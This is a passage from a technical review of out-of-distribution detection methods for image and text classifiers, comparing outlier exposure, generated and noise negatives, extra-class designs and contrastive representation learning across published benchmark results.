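
Such cases seem rare in the usual benchmarks. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nearly nine million varied web photographs as outliers. The table gives FPR95, with an average over seven test sets.

| Method and score | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 95.2% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 95.1% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
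| Extra class, its own probability | 95.2% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 95.2% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Fine-tuned energy | 94.1% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |

The averages are close, but they overstate how well the methods do on hard cases. Two of the seven test sets are noise, and outlier exposure made no mistakes on either or on photographs of classrooms. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, it lowered FPR95 by only six percentage points. Using the extra class's probability did worse on CIFAR-100 than ordinary training. That probability depends only on what separates CIFAR-10 from the outliers, and CIFAR-100 pictures probably resemble CIFAR-10 in most of those ways. With the datasets reversed, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 84.6%, slightly worse than the 80.6% from ordinary training.

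Outliers can affect a classifier even if its own loss never includes them. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator and an ordinary classifier with separate outputs but the same feature layers. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's average FPR95 fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. Its outputs were trained only with cross-entropy on familiar pictures, so the improvement must have come from the shared features. On CIFAR-100, the average fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%, so this benefit isn't reliable.

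### Generating negatives near the data

Collecting outliers isn't always practical, and most random ones are easy to reject. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced the loss that outlier exposure later used, but they generated the outliers. They first tested the loss on two clusters of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a large square, the network remained overconfident near the clusters. When they instead drew 100 outliers from a smaller square around the clusters, the network was confident only on the clusters and had low confidence everywhere else in the large square. They concluded that low confidence near the data might extend to points farther away.

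Lee and colleagues produced image outliers close to the training data with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones and to which the classifier assigns similar probabilities for every class. Together, these two objectives should produce images at the edge of the training distribution. They alternated between training the classifier and training the GAN.

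For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of scene photographs detected at the usual 95% threshold rose from 14.0% to 39.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Lee's team tuned a separate network for each test set, using samples from that set. When they ran the same code with its default settings and one network for all test sets, the GAN raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning that network on real outliers raised AUROC to 0.972.

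The gain may be small partly because a GAN doesn't cover the whole boundary of the training data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the training on two clusters in a plane. The generated points lay close to the clusters but varied little and left parts of the boundaries uncovered. Covering the boundary of a set of photographs is presumably much harder.

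### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues used noise because it requires no assumptions about which photographs might appear later. They started with random pixels or with training pictures whose pixels they had shuffled, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. This noise made up half of each training batch. In a stronger version, they searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made the network most confident on each noise picture, then trained it on the altered pictures.

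This table gives the average softmax confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Smoothed noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

After ordinary noise training, the classifier had the minimum possible confidence on new noise of the same kind, but a search near those noise images still found images on which it was almost fully confident. Training on these worst cases fixed this problem. On real photographs, confidence fell sharply for house numbers, perhaps because their large smooth patches resemble blurred noise, but didn't fall at all for CIFAR-100 or classrooms.

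Even the improvement on house numbers may depend on the details of training. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses worst-case noise training as one of its baselines, and there it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on the SVHN house numbers only from 84% to 82%.

Hendrycks and colleagues used training pictures distorted with noise as outliers, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting other OOD inputs.

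### Building low confidence into the model

Instead of training for low confidence, we can build it into the output. Suppose $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are explicit density models, such as mixtures of Gaussians, and the classifier's output follows the formula for $q^*$. Whatever label probabilities the network computes, its final confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{K} + w(x)\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

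With ten classes and $w(x) = 0.01$, the limit on confidence is 0.109. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is wider than $p_{\text{in}}$ in every direction, $w(x)$ goes to zero far from the data and confidence goes to $1/K$. In the two-Gaussian example, replacing the uniform source with a normal distribution of standard deviation 10 would keep confidence at 0.5 even at $x = 150$.

Meinke and Hein's 2020 CCU method takes this approach. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a version of CCU that uses noise lowered a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on uniform noise from 87% to 10%, the minimum for ten classes. Confidence fell only from 84% to 72% on SVHN and from 86% to 76% on CIFAR-100. The limit on confidence is useful only where the model of familiar inputs assigns a low density relative to the other model's, and density models often fail to do that for real photographs.

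### Negatives from optimal transport

Tang and colleagues generate ambiguous pictures by looking for gaps between training pictures. An autoencoder compresses each training picture into a code of 256 numbers, from which a decoder can approximately rebuild the picture. They then compute an optimal transport map, which turns a uniform distribution into the distribution of codes while moving probability as little as possible overall. The map divides the uniform distribution's space into cells, one per training picture.

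When two neighbouring cells lead to codes that point in very different directions, a small step across their border causes a large jump in the code. The method selects the 10% of borders with the largest angles between codes, blends the two codes at each border and decodes the blend into a picture. These pictures make up half of each training batch, and the loss on them favours equal probabilities across classes. The table gives average confidence for CIFAR-10 networks, and its last row gives the error on ordinary test pictures.

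| Test pictures | Ordinary | Worst-case noise | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84% | 82% | 56% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 82% | 81% | 65% |
| Textures | 86% | 79% | 68% | 49% |
| Classrooms | 77% | 65% | 69% | 30% |
| Test error | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

These are large reductions, and the method needs no outside photographs. Blending pictures or codes without using the borders left confidence substantially higher. But near-OOD pictures remain difficult, and the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is still 63%. The confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 56% to 62% on CIFAR-10 pictures.

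The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Average confidence on textures fell from 47% to 39%, but FPR95 stayed at about 66%. Test error rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' description of the method as not sacrificing accuracy.

### Negatives from unlabelled data

A system in use receives plenty of unlabelled inputs, some familiar and some not. Using all of them as negatives sounds harmful, but the formula for the best discriminator suggests that it can work. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the negatives are really familiar pictures. The discriminator's ideal output becomes

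$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1+\lambda\epsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda(1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This output still rises with $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the ranking stays the same unless every negative is familiar, but the absolute values change. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the output can't exceed 0.952 even for the most typical familiar picture. In a finite sample, the mislabelled pictures also make the ratio harder to learn.

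A discriminator can also learn from unlabelled pictures that we know to be familiar, whereas outlier exposure needs a label for every familiar picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training a discriminator and classifier together worked better than outlier exposure when only 10% of the training pictures had labels.

### How well the negatives cover what comes later

The most serious objection to all these methods is that nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. For example, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers and measured how many OOD pictures it detected at the 95% threshold. The share rose from 13.7% to 99.8% for house numbers, but fell from 14.0% to 10.5% for scene photographs and from 13.6% to 9.9% for small ImageNet pictures. A network can satisfy the extra loss by learning to recognise house numbers, which doesn't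 help it detect scenes.

In the opposite arrangement, a house-number classifier trained against CIFAR-10 pictures detected at least 99.9% of the OOD inputs in every test set, including three it had not been trained against. House numbers look so alike that a rule for telling them from varied photographs also excludes most other things, but there is no such easy rule for a classifier of varied photographs.

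This dependence makes Li and colleagues pessimistic, because features that separate familiar pictures from one kind of OOD picture often don't separate them from another. In their test, outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like the natural photographs used as outliers in training.

In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the benefits of training on varied outliers generalised to many unseen test sets. That is good evidence against the objection for far-OOD photographs. For near-OOD pictures, the evidence supports the objection, since results on CIFAR-100 improved only slightly and sometimes got worse.

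Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that the network found difficult, which improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but slightly worsened detection of inputs such as noise. In text experiments, however, outliers that were too easy to tell from the training data produced weaker detectors, because the networks relied on superficial cues.

### Far from the data

Vernekar and colleagues tested whether low confidence near the data extends to points farther away. They placed two clusters 20 units apart in a plane, trained a ReLU network to give low confidence to points near them, and tested it on a square 100 units wide. The network was still highly confident about many points far from both clusters, contrary to what Lee's team had hoped. The problem disappeared when the training outliers covered the whole square, but no finite sample can cover an unlimited space.

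Adding an extra class worked better. Trained with the same nearby outliers, the classifier correctly assigned the distant test points to that class. By the theorem on ReLU networks, one class eventually has the highest score along almost every ray, but here it can be the extra class. The final confidence may still be close to 1, but it then means that the input belongs to none of the original classes. Vernekar and colleagues note that training doesn't guarantee this outcome. PreLoad later guaranteed it by giving the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others.

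Networks trained on noise still become highly confident when noise pictures are scaled up enough. To reach 99.9% confidence, Hein and colleagues had to multiply the pictures by a median factor of 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-case noise, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary network. For CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9 with or without noise training. Noise training helped more on valid pictures. When they clipped the scaled pictures to the permitted pixel range, it reduced the share with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to zero for CIFAR-100.

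### Costs to accuracy

Teaching a network to be unsure about unusual pictures could make it worse at classifying unusual pictures of known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. They tested both versions on photographs of the same classes from two other collections and on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these pictures by more than 10%, and it also significantly reduced accuracy on the ordinary test set.

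Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, found that outlier exposure barely changed accuracy on ordinary test sets, from 95.16% to 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 77.19% on CIFAR-100. The weight on the outlier loss can't explain the disagreement, because they used a larger weight ($\lambda = 1$) than Li's team did ($\lambda = 0.5$). The two teams also used different networks and outliers, and either difference could be responsible. Bitterwolf's team didn't measure accuracy under covariate shift, so their experiments don't contradict the more worrying result.

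In theory, outlier exposure needn't change the predicted class as long as the shifted picture has some density under the training distribution. The ideal output adds the same amount to every class, so the most likely class remains the most likely, but its lead can become tiny. For a clearly recognisable cat with $w(x) = 0.01$ and ten classes, the ideal network gives "cat" a probability of 0.109 and every other class 0.099. A real network only approximates these values, and a small error is enough to change the predicted class. If the shifted picture has zero density under the training distribution, the loss doesn't favour the correct class at all.

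An extra class avoids this problem. It lowers the probabilities of all known classes by the same factor, so the ratio between the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" stays the same even when "none of these" is the most likely answer. A user could see both that the picture is unusual and which known class it most resembles. Shifted pictures could still end up in the extra class too often, and Li and colleagues argue that in many applications a correct answer is more valuable than a warning.

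## What does contrasting training examples with one another change?

Contrastive representation learning needs only the training set, whereas training against outliers also requires inputs from outside the data distribution. Contrastive learning teaches a network which training images belong together, which can preserve features that a classifier doesn't need but that would help identify an unfamiliar image. It doesn't specify what the network should output for such an image, so a detector still needs a separate out-of-distribution score.

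### The loss for one picture

Most of the detection methods in this area build on SimCLR, which needs no labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and make two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping, flipping or changing the colours.
2. Compute a feature vector for every copy. A small extra network, the projection head, maps it to a shorter vector.
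3. Pick one copy as the anchor. Its positive is the other copy of the same picture, and its negatives are the copies of all the other pictures.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the anchor and each candidate, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
5. Divide the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ and apply a softmax. The loss is minus the log of the positive's probability.

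With similarity $s_+$ for the positive and $s_i$ for the negatives, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}.$$

This is cross-entropy again, but the "classes" are the candidates in the batch. The table gives an example with three negatives.

| Candidate | Similarity | Probability, $\tau = 0.5$ | Probability, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.620 | 0.997 |
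| Negative | 0.3 | 0.187 | 0.0025 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| Negative | −0.2 | 0.069 | 0.00002 |
| Loss | | 0.48 | 0.003 |

At the lower temperature the loss is almost zero, so training has little left to change. The push on the closest negative is about 15 times weaker than at $\tau = 0.5$. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) suggests that this early saturation produces worse features. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 0.895 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.667 at 0.001.

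### Which ratio the optimum estimates

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out what the best possible similarity would be. Call the anchor $c$, and suppose the positive comes from $p(x \mid c)$ and the negatives from the data distribution $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is

$$\frac{p(x_i \mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid c)/p(x_j)}.$$

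The softmax matches this if $e^{s(x,c)/\tau}$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, whatever the number of negatives.

Noise-contrastive estimation also learns a ratio, $p(x)/n(x)$, but its denominator is the density of noise, which covers regions without data. When training examples are contrasted with one another, both the numerator and the denominator describe training pictures. Suppose the data consists of 1,000 equally common photographs of cats and dogs, and no two photographs can produce the same altered copy. The ratio is then 1,000 for two copies of the same photograph and 0 for copies of different ones. For a photograph of an aeroplane, both densities are zero and the ratio is undefined, so training affects the output there only indirectly.

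Estimating the ratio accurately doesn't seem to make the features more useful. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) introduces a modified loss that estimates the ratio consistently, but the modification did not improve self-supervised learning.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the effect on the features more directly. They scale each feature vector $f(x)$ to length 1, so all vectors lie on a sphere. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

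$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two copies of one picture, and $x^-$ is drawn independently from the data. The first term is lowest when both copies always get the same vector, which Wang and Isola call alignment. If the network can spread the vectors evenly over the sphere, the second term is lowest when it does so, which they call uniformity.

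If the length of the features were not fixed, a network could make the softmax arbitrarily sharp by scaling them up, just as a classifier can lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits.

Perfect uniformity would be bad for a detector that uses these vectors. If familiar pictures covered the sphere evenly, every direction would be equally dense and none would look unfamiliar. Real networks don't reach this point, since a network can't achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite training set. Most detectors also use the feature vector from before the projection head.

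### Adding labels

SimCLR treats two different photographs of cats as negatives and pushes them apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, instead count every picture of the anchor's class as a positive. If $P$ is the set of positives, $A$ is the set of all candidates and $s_a$ is the anchor's similarity to candidate $a$, the loss for one anchor is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\log\frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s_a/\tau}}.$$

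Suppose the candidate with similarity 0.3 in the earlier example shows another cat. At $\tau = 0.5$, the two positives contribute 0.48 and 1.68, which average to a loss of 1.08. Raising the second cat's similarity to 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.84, whereas under SimCLR it would raise the loss. The loss can't fall below 0.69, because the two cats' probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

After contrastive training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the features and train a linear classifier on them with cross-entropy. The last layer's output therefore still indicates only which known class fits best. A ResNet-200 trained this way reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best earlier result for that architecture.

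### Features that a classifier can discard

The main argument for using contrastive training in detection comes from *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020). A classifier only has to keep the features that separate its classes. If an unfamiliar picture differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may have discarded that feature before any OOD score can use it. Contrastive training requires the network to tell individual pictures apart, even within a class, which encourages it to keep more features.

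Winkens and colleagues illustrate the effect of contrastive training with points in a plane. Two classes differ in the first coordinate, $x_1$, so a network can classify them perfectly while ignoring the second, $x_2$. Suppose the classes lie around $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. A network that computes only $x_1$ gives an unfamiliar point at $(1, 5)$ the same features as a typical member of the second class. In the paper's example, a density estimated over a classifier's features detected the unfamiliar points with an AUROC of 0.67. With contrastive training, the features also depended on $x_2$, and the AUROC rose to 1.00.

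This addresses the overlap that Pearce and colleagues found in feature space, which changing the score can't fix. But the loss rewards keeping a feature only if it varies among the training pictures and the random alterations leave it mostly intact. A feature that doesn't vary can't help to tell the pictures apart, and the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change.

Keeping more features can make OOD detection worse. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and used the other nine as OOD inputs. The average AUROC was 0.879. When they stopped altering the colours in the copies of each training image, which lets the network keep more colour information, it fell to 0.788. Colour probably makes the copies too easy to match, so the network learns less about shapes.

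### Joint training and a feature density

Winkens and colleagues train the network in two stages. They first use the contrastive loss alone for 1,000 epochs. They then use the sum of the contrastive loss and 100 times the cross-entropy, for another 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100. They apply label smoothing to the cross-entropy so that each class forms a tighter cluster.

For detection, they fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors $z$ of each class $c$, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. For vectors with $n$ entries, the score is

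$$s(x) = \max_c\Big[-(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - \log\big((2\pi)^n\det\Sigma_c\big)\Big].$$

Unlike the usual Mahalanobis score, this one lets classes have different shapes. The table gives AUROC, with the training set before the arrow and the OOD set after it. The first two rows are results from earlier work listed in the paper.

| Method | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → SVHN |
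|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.757 | 0.933 | 0.984 |
| Feature density, ordinary training | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| Feature density, label smoothing | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| Feature density, contrastive training | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
| Feature density, both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

The full method roughly matched outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 without using any outliers. But label smoothing alone helped about as much as contrastive training alone, although it doesn't train the network to keep extra features. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from tidier clusters, which suit a Gaussian score. (Kalampalikis and colleagues found that label smoothing often made detection worse, but they used softmax confidence as the score.) Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, so contrastive training also helps.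 On the hardest pair, the full method was only 0.012 better than the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier.

To see where contrastive training helps, Winkens and colleagues trained classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar classes together and measured how often the classifiers confused the two. For the CIFAR-100 images that were easiest to confuse with CIFAR-10 classes, contrastive training raised AUROC by 18 percentage points. It still failed on some near-OOD classes. For example, a network trained to recognize cars and trucks accepted many pickup trucks and buses as familiar. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the network isn't guaranteed to learn the features it needs.

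The method also needs a large network. The experiments used a ResNet-50 with three times the usual width, and at normal width AUROC on the hardest pair fell from 0.783 to 0.742. A low temperature was harmful here too, and at 0.01 networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN no better than chance. The best temperature overall was 1.

### Rotated copies as negatives

CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") adds negatives from outside the training distribution. Tack and colleagues rotate each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train the network to push the rotated versions away from the original, as it would different pictures, and to predict which rotation was applied. A picture of an upside-down horse is not a normal training picture but resembles one, much like the near-OOD outliers that other methods try to generate.

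Their basic score for an input with projected vector $z(x)$, before any scaling to length 1, is

$$s(x) = \max_m \cos\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\,\|z(x)\|,$$

where $x_m$ runs over the training pictures. The length of the vector is informative because it tends to be greater for familiar pictures, even though the loss depends only on angles. The full score combines this quantity over all four rotations with the output of the rotation classifier.

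In the test with one CIFAR-10 class at a time, adding rotated negatives raised AUROC from 0.879 to 0.916, and also adding rotation prediction raised it to 0.943. The best earlier method reached 0.901. Using the rotated copies as positives instead lowered AUROC to 0.765. CSI's features were no better than SimCLR's for ordinary classification. When Tack and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each set of features, accuracy was 90.2% for CSI and 90.5% for SimCLR.

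Which alteration helps depends on the data. On a dataset of textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made detection worse and adding noise improved it.

Tack and colleagues also tried real outliers as negatives, and detection got worse. They explain that the contrastive loss pushes outliers away from each other as well as from the training data, so the model also learns to tell outliers apart, which is unnecessary for detecting them. Outlier exposure avoids this by giving every outlier the same target.

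With labels, CSI can train an ordinary classifier. The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks, using softmax confidence as the score.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0% | 6.4% | 0.886 | 0.858 |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.8% | 5.6% | 0.973 | 0.886 |
| CSI with labels | 94.8% | 4.4% | 0.965 | 0.905 |

All three networks end in a softmax, so the differences come from the features. Ordinary supervised contrastive training helped less on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.9% but slightly lowered AUROC on five of eight OOD datasets. CSI had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy on all eight, which suggests that the rotated negatives matter.

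### Detection without labels

Sehwag and colleagues trained a network with SimCLR and then fit a single Gaussian to all the training features, using no labels in either step. Their method, SSD, scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of those features. They compared it with a supervised network that had the same training budget and also used Mahalanobis distance.

| Training set → OOD set | AUROC, supervised | AUROC, SSD |
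|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.553 | 0.696 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.840 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet → textures | 0.851 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | 0.755 | 0.452 |

STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, so a method that learns from each picture individually may improve results more there. SSD did worse than guessing on ImageNet-O, whose pictures of new classes were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers.

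Sehwag and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.452 to 0.894 by using a few examples of the OOD data. They fitted a second Gaussian to one picture from each ImageNet-O class and subtracted an input's distance to it from the input's distance to the Gaussian for familiar pictures. The resulting score is essentially a density ratio. The improvement shows that the features contained the necessary information, but distance from familiar pictures alone was not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs.

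SSD+, a version of SSD that uses labels, trains with the supervised contrastive loss. When trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from about 0.55 to 0.721. With softmax confidence as the score, a small classifier trained on the same features reached 0.783, and an ordinary cross-entropy network reached 0.780. A large gain under one score can therefore almost disappear when each network uses its best score.

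### Distance to the nearest training pictures

Gaussians may fit the feature clusters poorly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features of each class failed a statistical test for being Gaussian. Their score does not assume Gaussian features. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training vector, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. They treat inputs as unfamiliar when this distance is large.

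The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Training set and loss | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | – | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, supervised contrastive | – | 63.2% | 38.5% |

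Both the score and the training loss seem to matter. However, the CIFAR-10 network with the contrastive loss trained for 500 epochs, and the cross-entropy network for 100. The contrastive network was also more accurate, at 95.1% against 94.2%. Longer training and higher accuracy can improve detection regardless of the loss. The comparison between scores is more reliable than the comparison between losses because it applies both scores to the same network.

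On near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, the contrastive CIFAR-10 network had an FPR95 of 38.8%. Outlier exposure did worse on this pair of datasets in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, with an FPR95 of 54.1%. The networks differed, but this is some evidence that contrastive training helps with near-OOD images, where training on random outliers helps least.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 is essential, since FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher without it. Familiar pictures tend to have longer feature vectors, which can be far apart even when their directions are similar. For example, two familiar vectors of length 10 at an angle of 70 degrees are 11.5 apart, while an unfamiliar vector of length 3 at a right angle to the first is only 10.4 from it. After scaling, these distances are 1.15 and 1.41, so the familiar vector is closer. Tack and colleagues also use length, but as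 a separate factor, so it can't distort the comparison of directions.

With feature vectors scaled to a fixed length, the nearest-neighbour score compares only their directions, which is a drawback far from the training data. As an input moves away along a ray, a ReLU network's feature vector eventually grows in a straight line, so its direction approaches a limit. If that limit is close to the direction of a cluster of training vectors, the score will accept the input however far away it is. Contrastive training doesn't prevent this because it uses no negative examples that far from the data.

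### Spreading the classes apart

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that the supervised contrastive loss doesn't separate the classes enough. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with it, the average angle between familiar and unfamiliar pictures was only about 30 degrees. Their method, CIDER, gives each class $c$ a prototype $\mu_c$, a running average of its feature vectors scaled to length 1. It combines two losses. The compactness loss pulls each picture's vector $z$ towards the prototype of its own class $y$:

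$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\log\frac{e^{z^\top\mu_{y}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z^\top\mu_j/\tau}}.$$

The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of the $C$ classes apart:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau}\Big).$$

If a fox falls between cats and dogs, widening the angle between those classes should leave it farther from both.

The compactness loss is ordinary cross-entropy for a classifier whose logits are $z^\top\mu_j/\tau$. Unlike a standard classifier, CIDER fixes the lengths of the vectors, uses class averages as the last layer's weights and adds the dispersion loss. With enough dimensions, the dispersion loss is lowest for the same evenly spread arrangement that regularised cross-entropy favours in Pearce and colleagues' analysis, so CIDER directly enforces an arrangement that ordinary training only approximates.

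With CIFAR-100 as the training set and nearest neighbours as the score, average FPR95 was 60.2% with the supervised contrastive loss and 46.9% with CIDER. AUROC rose only from 0.861 to 0.877. Much of the gain came from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, where FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2%. On Places365, which also contains scenes, FPR95 hardly changed and AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.734. Softmax confidence with ordinary cross-entropy did slightly better there, with an AUROC of 0.742.

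Recent work continues to change the geometry of the features. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) places the classes in hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, in which each general category branches into many specific ones. Across 13 datasets and 13 scores, the method outperformed existing ones trained on the same data with the same networks, and it beat leading contrastive methods too. If that result holds up, a good arrangement of the classes may matter more than contrasting individual pictures. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) develops class prototypes further, and *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies features on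 a sphere to time series.

### Contrasting sentences

Altered copies are harder to make for text, since changing a word can change the meaning. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, therefore used class labels to choose the positives. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, separately on four datasets. Two contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, one contains questions labelled by type, and one contains newsgroup posts labelled by topic. They used text from other tasks as OOD inputs.

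They added one of two contrastive losses to the usual cross-entropy: the supervised contrastive loss or a loss based on squared distances between feature vectors. The second loss pulls sentences of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart until their squared distance exceeds a margin. The margin is the largest squared distance within any class in the batch. The table gives average FPR95.

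| Added loss | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 7.3% |
| Supervised contrastive | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Margin-based | 33.7% | 1.7% |

Changing the score helped far more than changing the loss, and the supervised contrastive loss made both scores worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gradient of this loss becomes too small once the classes are moderately well separated. The margin-based loss also worked well with cosine distance (an FPR95 of 3.0%), so the type of distance doesn't explain the difference between the two contrastive losses. Neither loss noticeably changed accuracy.

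These were mostly far-OOD tests, since a film review has little in common with a short factual question. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues left one class out of the training data and used it as the OOD set. The margin-based loss raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score only from 0.755 to 0.766 for questions and from 0.772 to 0.785 for newsgroup posts. For questions, FPR95 worsened from 56.1% to 61.3%.

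## Do contrastive objectives beat cross-entropy in controlled comparisons?

Contrastive methods lose most of their reported lead over cross-entropy when both losses get the same network, similar training and a suitable score. Papers that introduce a contrastive method usually report a large lead. In controlled comparisons, contrastive and related losses often stay slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy is usually as good or better on datasets with more classes.

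### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) report typical results in *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored inputs by nearest-neighbour distance. Average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.946 with cross-entropy, 0.972 with the supervised contrastive loss and 0.973 with CIDER.

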